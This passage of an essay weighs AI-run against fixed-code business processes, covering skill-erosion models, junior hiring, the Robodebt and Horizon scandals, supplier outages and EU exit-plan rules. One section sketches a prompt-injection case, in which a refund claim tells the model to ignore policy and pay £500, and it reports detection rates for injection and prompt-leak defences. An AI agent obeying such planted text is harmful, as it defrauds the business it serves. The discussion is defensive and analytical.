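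A firm may let skill decline even when it knows exactly what it is losing. Caosun and Aral (2026) show how in *The Augmentation Trap*, using a model of one worker. In the simplest version, AI helps experts and novices equally. The worker starts with a skill S of 1, and the firm chooses the intensity of AI use, u, from 0 (no AI) to 1 (AI for everything).

Output has two parts. The worker's own contribution is (1 − u)S, and the AI's is (α + S − u)u, where α is the benefit that doesn't depend on the worker's skill. The −u inside the second bracket reflects the fact that firms hand over the easiest tasks first, so each further task brings less benefit. Adding the parts together gives

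output = S + αu − u²

Using AI also displaces practice. Skill gradually moves towards 1 − u, so a worker who uses AI at half intensity ends up with half their potential skill. How much AI the firm chooses depends on κ, the speed at which skill changes, and δ, the rate at which the firm discounts the future. At δ = 0.1, output a year from now counts for about 10% less than output today. The best choice for the firm is

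u = ½ × [α − κ / (δ + κ)]

The fraction κ / (δ + κ) is the future cost of lost skill, as the firm values it today. With α = 1, κ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, that cost is 0.75 and u is 0.125. These values appear on one of Caosun and Aral's charts. The last column below applies the same formulas to a manager who discounts the future at 50% a year, perhaps because their bonus depends on this year's results.

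| | No AI | Patient firm | Impatient manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of AI use | 0 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Output at first | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Skill in the long run | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Output in the long run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| When output falls below its starting level | Never | After about 7 years | After about 4 years |

The patient firm is right to adopt AI. It gains about 11% immediately, and the loss of less than 2% comes much later. Discounting all future output at its own rate, the firm comes out about 1.6% ahead of one that never adopted AI.

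The impatient manager also considers their own choice a good one. But someone who discounts the future at 10%, such as a worker with a long career ahead, would value the resulting output at about 2% less than if the firm had never adopted AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap.

At the patient firm's discount rate, a better AI, with α above 1.25, raises output permanently even though skill declines. Appiah's motorists, who gave up roadside repairs for more reliable cars, would be an example.

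The model shows that a rational loss of skill is possible, but it is a poor basis for predicting one. In the model, losing practice damages skill much more than the evidence on experts suggests. The Boeing 747 pilots could still fly by hand despite little practice, and the experienced Norwegian endoscopists showed no clear decline. The model also keeps the AI's quality fixed, though AI has been improving quickly. Skill also changes by the same rule whether AI or fixed code replaces the practice.

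*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar result by treating AI assistance and human effort as perfect substitutes. Under that assumption, people make less effort when they get more help, and their skill declines. The assumption is more realistic for someone who copies answers than for someone who asks for an explanation. In a version of the model where nearly everyone stays at the highest skill level, productivity doesn't fall.

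Lost skill also makes the decision hard to reverse. A shop with capable clerks might stop using a model if the price rose above $1 per dispute. A few years later, the clerks may be so slow that settling a dispute by hand would cost $3, and the shop would keep paying the supplier up to that much. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes this kind of lock-in mathematically. The lock-in occurs when the loss of skill outweighs the opposing tendency of AI-assisted work to become less profitable as more people do it.

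The timing of practice may matter as well as the amount. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) simulates a person who uses AI 40% of the time. Their skill stays close to its average if they switch back and forth often, but alternates between expertise and deep erosion if they use AI for long spells, even though the average is the same. If real skill behaves like the simulation, a company that wants its clerks ready at any moment would do better to give them an hour of practice a week than one week a year.

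### Rivals, leavers and missing juniors

Competition can make a patient firm behave like an impatient one. In the worked example above, the patient firm begins with about 9% less output than a rival run by the impatient manager, and needs nearly three years to catch up. A firm with thin profit margins may not survive that long, and its shareholders may not wait.

Staff who leave take their skill with them. In the refund department, a 25% yearly chance of a serious fault makes the practice worth $10,000 a year, more than the $7,500 it costs. But if 40% of the practised clerks have moved to other employers by the time the fault occurs, the department receives only $6,000 of that benefit. The department would then have a rational reason to stop the practice, even though the clerks and their new employers would also have gained from it.

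The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that training that is useful everywhere raises what other firms will pay a worker, so in a competitive market the employer who paid for it recovers nothing. Singh and colleagues find that this holds in their model when workers care little about how much skill a job builds. When workers care a lot and firms all pay similar wages, a firm may train people to attract them. It then concentrates the training on its more skilled staff, whereas a firm with no rivals for its workers would concentrate it on the least skilled, who are the cheapest to bring up to a useful standard. Even if two firms are identical, one can end up training people and the other hiring them.

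These results are theoretical, but some companies do require practice. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI, according to BCG research that Singh and colleagues cite.

Firms can also save by hiring fewer beginners. Experts often teach juniors in exchange for help with routine work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models this exchange as an apprenticeship. When a machine does the routine work, juniors have nothing to offer in return for the teaching.

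*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Soon after the firm adopts AI, it needs fewer juniors and benefits immediately from the saving. In the main scenario, there is no loss of output until 2032, and output is only 1.5% lower by 2035. By then, however, the firm's capacity for work that the AI doesn't cover has fallen by 41%. A company that watched only its output would notice the problem years late.

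The dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Catrinescu sets the speed of AI adoption in advance and has no measurement of how quickly AI absorbs experts' knowledge, which the paper identifies as its weakest parameter.

Recent hiring data are inconclusive on whether AI is reducing the number of juniors. Catrinescu cites American payroll data in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. Entry-level advertisements on the job site Indeed fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior ones rose by 14.7%. But American employers surveyed in spring planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026, and the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area mainly to a cooling economy. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes the research as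 unresolved. Some of the studies it cites find no distinct fall in junior hiring since language models arrived, and in another, AI's apparent effect shrinks after the researchers account for remote work.

Whatever the cause, a firm that hires no juniors now will have fewer experienced staff to promote later. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed, and that these gains may not outlast their careers. The argument is strongest for firms that depend on knowledge of their own clients and systems, because they can't hire people with that knowledge from a competitor.

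### Companies that have cut back

Well-documented cases of companies giving up AI are hard to find. A user called antipurist asked Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, *Do you know of any company that went back to hand-written code?* Commenters suggested Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank of Australia, but others who had read the news reports pointed out that these companies had rehired people and kept using AI.

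According to press coverage quoted in the discussion, Ford's chief operating officer said the company had relied too much on automated quality systems without getting results. Experienced engineers came back, rebuilt the data supply for Ford's AI, reprogrammed the automated systems and mentored junior staff. Ford needed their skill to repair the automation, and a calculation based on tokens leaves out the cost of that skill.

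The small firms in the discussion mostly limited AI instead of abandoning it. One with 15 engineers writes its most important code by hand and uses AI for routine parts such as account pages. A start-up uses AI only to review code that people have written, and says it has almost no accumulated mess and can fix problems quickly. The founder of another was considering rewriting the core of its product without AI, because the code had quickly become untidy again after an earlier clean-up. The developers agreed that AI had contributed to the mess but weren't keen to work without it.

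One commenter's wife, a doctor, went back to typing her own notes because checking and shortening the AI's version took up the time it saved. These anecdotes are anonymous, and no commenter gave costs or error rates from before and after the change. Still, they suggest that companies cut back on AI because checking and repair become a nuisance, rather than to preserve skills. Only one commenter, a programmer who writes some code by hand to be ready for job interviews, mentioned practising to keep a skill.

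## Is a process with less AI safer and more dependable?

The companies that cut back on AI mostly wanted to spend less time checking and repairing its work. Fixed code should help, because it treats identical cases the same way and people can test it before it handles real ones. But a program can apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people, as one did in Australia.

### What an organisation gains from fixed code

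In Trooskens and colleagues' function-calling test, the compiled programs always gave the same output for the same input, while the model working directly did so about 95% of the time. The gain was modest on these simple tasks, but it should be larger where an agent chooses its own steps, since Malik puts the reproducibility of agent-run procedures at only about 50%.

An organisation can also test fixed code thoroughly before using it. Trooskens and colleagues scan each generated program for security flaws, check that it is well formed, run it in isolation on sample data and compare its output with known correct answers. If a program fails, the model writes it again. Passing these tests is better evidence of how fixed code will behave in future runs than it would be for an agent.

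Fixed code also gives outsiders fewer chances to manipulate a model. Suppose a customer adds a line to a refund claim telling the model to ignore the policy and pay £500. This is called prompt injection, and an agent that can issue credits might issue the payment. In a codified process, the model might only output whether the item was a gift, while code takes the amount from the order. The most the customer could then do is cause a false "yes". That might still get them a refund on a late return, so limiting the model's answers reduces the damage but doesn't prevent fraud.

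Hostile text can attack ordinary code too. If a program inserts whatever a customer types into a database command, someone could type part of a command instead of an order number and perhaps read other people's records. Programmers know how to prevent this, but code written by a model may contain the flaw. Trooskens and colleagues tested defences against both kinds of attack:

| What the defence checks | What it looks for | Share it caught |
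|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Instructions meant to manipulate the model | 95.8% |
| Generated code | Security flaws, such as openings to the database | 75% |
| Outgoing text | Signs that the model has leaked confidential instructions | 12.5% |

The first result came from 30 inputs, and the published percentages are consistent with the defence catching 23 of 24 attacks. The code check caught 15 of 20 programs with known flaws and raised no false alarms on 20 sound ones. With so few programs, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Trooskens and colleagues say the poor third result reflects their simulation, not how the defence would perform in real use, but the test gives no reason to rely on that defence.

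A flaw that the code check misses is present every time the program runs, so an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly. An organisation that converts work to code therefore still needs someone who can review the program's security.

### Can safety fall when the model is removed?

Malik claims that it doesn't. On Microsoft's network platform, each promotion towards fixed code is supposed to preserve or improve every safety property that the platform tracks. Malik calls this safety monotonicity, meaning that safety never goes down, and bases the argument on four properties:

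| | Agent-run | Hybrid | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of each run | Full | Full | Full |
| Reproducibility | About 50% | About 90% | 100% |
| What limits the damage from a bad action | A person's approval | Automatic checks on the form of the data | Logic that engineers can check before it runs |
| Compliance with rules | Depends on a person being present | Built in | Built in |

None of these properties measures whether the action was right. Suppose a playbook restarts a faulty network port, and in all 50 of its successful trial runs a second route carried the traffic during the restart. One night, engineers have closed the second route for maintenance. The playbook restarts the port anyway and cuts customers off, because the trial runs hadn't shown that the second route mattered. An engineer asked to approve the restart might have remembered the maintenance.

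The automatic demotion might not help either. Unlike the program that broke after the firmware update, this playbook would run successfully, so nothing would trigger a demotion if nobody had written a rule about the second route.

Malik's production results cannot show that safety rose with each promotion, because the paper gives no separate error rates for agent-run, hybrid and deterministic playbooks. Reproducibility must have risen, because fixed code is reproducible by definition.

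The safety claim is more convincing when it is limited to faults like those a playbook has already handled. For these, a well-tested playbook is probably at least as safe as an agent that works out the repair from scratch. Malik also sensibly bases each playbook's autonomy on its own record, so a more capable model does not automatically get more freedom.

Errors in fixed code also affect the same people each time. If an AI agent wrongly refuses 2% of refund claims at random, a customer who tries again will probably succeed. If a program wrongly refuses all claims for gifts, and these make up 2% of claims, its error rate is the same, but those customers will be refused however often they apply.

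### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and their payment depends on that fortnight's income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that, from 2015, an automated system compared these reports with the tax office's annual figures. It divided a person's annual pay evenly across 26 fortnights and looked for fortnights in which the average exceeded what the person had reported. Anyone who couldn't show that they had reported correctly received a demand for repayment.

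Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. The system averages her annual pay of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it counts A$13,000 as unreported earnings from her time on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she gets a demand for A$6,500 that she doesn't owe.

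According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. The automated system applied the same calculation without the evidence that had made it reasonable.

The Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a parliamentary inquiry's report. It pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the system calculated debts and notified people.

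### Why nobody stopped it

The Department of Human Services, which developed the scheme, had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014, its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. That figure doesn't measure how large the differences were, but it was enough to show that the method was unreliable. Trooskens and colleagues require this kind of comparison before they deploy a program. The department went ahead anyway, with plans for 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion.

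In 2014, a legal adviser at the Department of Social Services, which administered benefits law, also warned that averaging might not comply with that law. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, Human Services responded by removing references to averaging from its proposal. The version that went to a committee of Cabinet said that the way officials assessed income would not change.

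The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled staff at Social Services while preparing the 2015 proposal. In 2017, the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, and did not refer anyone for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

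In March 2017, a tribunal ruled in one recipient's case that averaging gave too little evidence to establish a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averaging on other people. The Ombudsman nevertheless reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law, and ministers and officials then cited the report to defend it. The department stopped using averaging only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method were unlawful.

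With fixed code, one successful appeal can reveal a mistake in every case that depended on the same rule. This helps only if someone looks for the wider problem, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal cases. The fixed rule also made the harm easier to reverse. Once the government accepted that averaging was invalid, it cancelled all the debts based on it and promised to repay the money. If an AI model had decided each case without a fixed rule, officials might have had to review the cases one by one.

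Automation contributed to the harm Robodebt caused, along with bad policy and dishonest officials. Staff could not easily have raised so many debts by hand, and some would probably have noticed that people's payslips contradicted the averages. The summary by the Attorney-General's Department describes the removal of people from the process as a key factor in the harm.

The rule was easy to understand, so readable code would not have prevented the scheme while officials concealed how it worked. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to challenge them, and publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

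### The Post Office's Horizon system

Robodebt's software did what officials had designed it to do, but Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, did not work as designed. The subpostmasters who ran local branches had to account for any cash the system showed as missing. If such a system recorded a £5,000 cash delivery twice, the branch would appear £5,000 short even though nobody had taken anything.

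The Post Office treated such shortfalls as debts or crimes. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports the public inquiry's finding that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and all but 50 to 60 were convicted. Some 236 went to prison. According to The Independent, the wrongful convictions took place between 1999 and 2015, and about 10,000 people were eligible for the compensation schemes when the inquiry published its first volume in July 2025. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, saw a real possibility that 13 suicides were connected to Horizon.

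Staff at Fujitsu, the technology company behind Horizon, knew that it contained bugs. In an excerpt quoted by The Post Office Project, Williams also concluded that some Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known that the earlier version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office kept insisting that the data were always accurate.

There is not yet a full explanation of why people allowed this to continue, because Williams left his conclusions on blame for a later volume, The Independent reported. By May 2026, police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

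A branch manager can count the cash but can't inspect the software, so to disprove a shortfall they need records and expertise that belong to the accuser and its supplier. Even if an expert could trace the error to a particular line of code, that doesn't help a manager who can't get an expert to look.

Neither case shows that fixed code is more dangerous than AI. Public inquiries are held after disasters, so they leave out software that works well, such as a payroll program that has paid people correctly for twenty years. An AI model could also have produced false debts, perhaps with a persuasive explanation for each. But both cases undermine the assumption that conventional software is safe because it is predictable. Staff may also become complacent about a program that rarely fails, as they do with a reliable model.

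### When the model is unavailable

Fixed code has a clearer advantage in continuity. A process that uses a model for every case stops when the model's supplier has an outage, unless staff can take over. How much work an organisation loses depends on what those staff can do.

Suppose a refund department has ten clerks who each settle 40 disputes a day with a model, or 20 without one if they have kept up the skill. The model is down for a whole day. Afterwards, the department can clear 40 disputes a day from the backlog on top of its normal work. The table compares four versions of the department, all of which normally settle 400 disputes a day:

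| | Settled during the outage | Backlog | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on every case, clerks can't work without it | 0 | 400 | 10 |
| Model on every case, clerks can work without it | 200 | 200 | 5 |
| Fixed code that needs a model for a fifth of cases | 320 | 80 | 2 |
| Fixed code with no model | 400 | 0 | 0 |

These invented figures show why skill and codification can both protect an organisation. They also show that a bounded model call leaves some exposure. Fixed code also depends on servers and a database, and a fault in either could stop all four versions of the department.

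A second model supplier would help with short outages. If each supplier is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down together 0.01% of the time, or about an hour a year. The real figure could be much higher if both rent computers from the same cloud company.

When a supplier retires a model, customers usually have time to prepare, but the replacement may decide some cases differently. The department would have to run old disputes through the new model and review every decision that changed. If 3% of 1,000 test decisions changed, someone would have to review 30 cases. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that a model update may also require new tests of their system. Code that has passed its tests doesn't change when the model that wrote it is retired, but the results of any remaining model calls might.

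A supplier can also raise its prices, restrict what customers may do with a model or stop serving a particular company. An organisation can reduce these risks by running an open-weight model on its own computers, because the supplier can't withdraw a copy that the customer already has. The organisation then needs staff to maintain the model, and may have to accept lower quality.

Conventional software creates the same kind of dependence if an outside company owns it. The Finnish accounting firm had to pay the supplier of its old program to trace missing figures, and the Post Office relied on a supplier whose staff knew about the faults. A company reduces this dependence by owning the code and employing people who understand it. It can neglect to do so whether or not the code contains AI.

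### Exit plans for financial firms

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses to prepare for the loss of important technology suppliers. Article 28 requires an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. An insurer that relies on a supplier's model to settle claims would probably need an exit strategy for it.

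The strategy has to allow for the supplier failing, the service getting worse and the contract ending. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking regulatory requirements or harming its service to clients. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Article 30 requires the contract to provide an adequate transition period, during which the supplier continues the service.

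DORA covers conventional software services as well as AI, so an insurer can't avoid the duty by replacing a rented model with a rented rules-based program. Article 28 doesn't explicitly require claims handlers to practise without the system. But an insurer that plans to bring the work in-house needs people who can do it, and a realistic test would show whether it has them.

A shop that settles refunds has no such legal duty, but the same questions would be useful to it. If it plans to move to another model, it should test that model on its own disputes. If it plans to return the work to clerks, it should find out how many disputes they can settle correctly in a day.

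### Withdrawing the model in stages

An organisation that wants to replace a model with fixed code can avoid much of the risk by running both for a while. At first, the code only records what it would have decided while the existing process still decides each case, so errors in the code don't harm customers.

The trial has to cover a full cycle of the work. At the Finnish accounting firm, running both systems through one year-end would probably have exposed the missing depreciation figures. A June trial of the refund code would miss the returns that follow Christmas, so the shop should also run the code on disputes from the previous January.

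The number of cases matters too. If 3,000 representative cases produce no serious errors, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. At 400 disputes a day, reaching 3,000 cases takes eight working days.

Code extracted from the model's past decisions may repeat the model's mistakes, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the code is right. Experienced clerks should decide a random sample of cases without seeing either answer. When the clerks, the code and the model disagree, someone has to find out which is right and why, and record the reason beside the rule.

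The shop should decide before the trial which results would stop the change. Otherwise, managers who have already promised savings may find reasons to accept a bad result, as happened when nearly every averaged debt in the Australian analysis differed from the manually calculated one. Someone who does not benefit from the savings should have the authority to stop the change.

If the results are good, the shop can let the code settle a small share of low-value disputes and increase the share gradually. Customers need a way to reach a person who can overturn a decision, and when a complaint succeeds, the shop should check other cases decided under the same rule. Clerks should keep auditing a random sample of cases, because products and customers change after the trial ends.

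The old process should remain available as a fallback. Microsoft's platform can return a broken playbook to a version that uses a model, but a shop that has cancelled its model contract can't do that. It could keep a small contract for difficult cases, rely on its clerks, or do both. Sending clerks 20 disputes a day, 5% of the total, would fill one clerk's working day at the unaided rate and give the staff regular practice if they took turns.

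The shop also needs to rehearse the fallback. A manager could switch off the code one morning without warning, pass the disputes to the clerks, and count how many they settle and how many they get right. If the clerks can't do the work, the shop can turn the code back on and start training them before a real failure.
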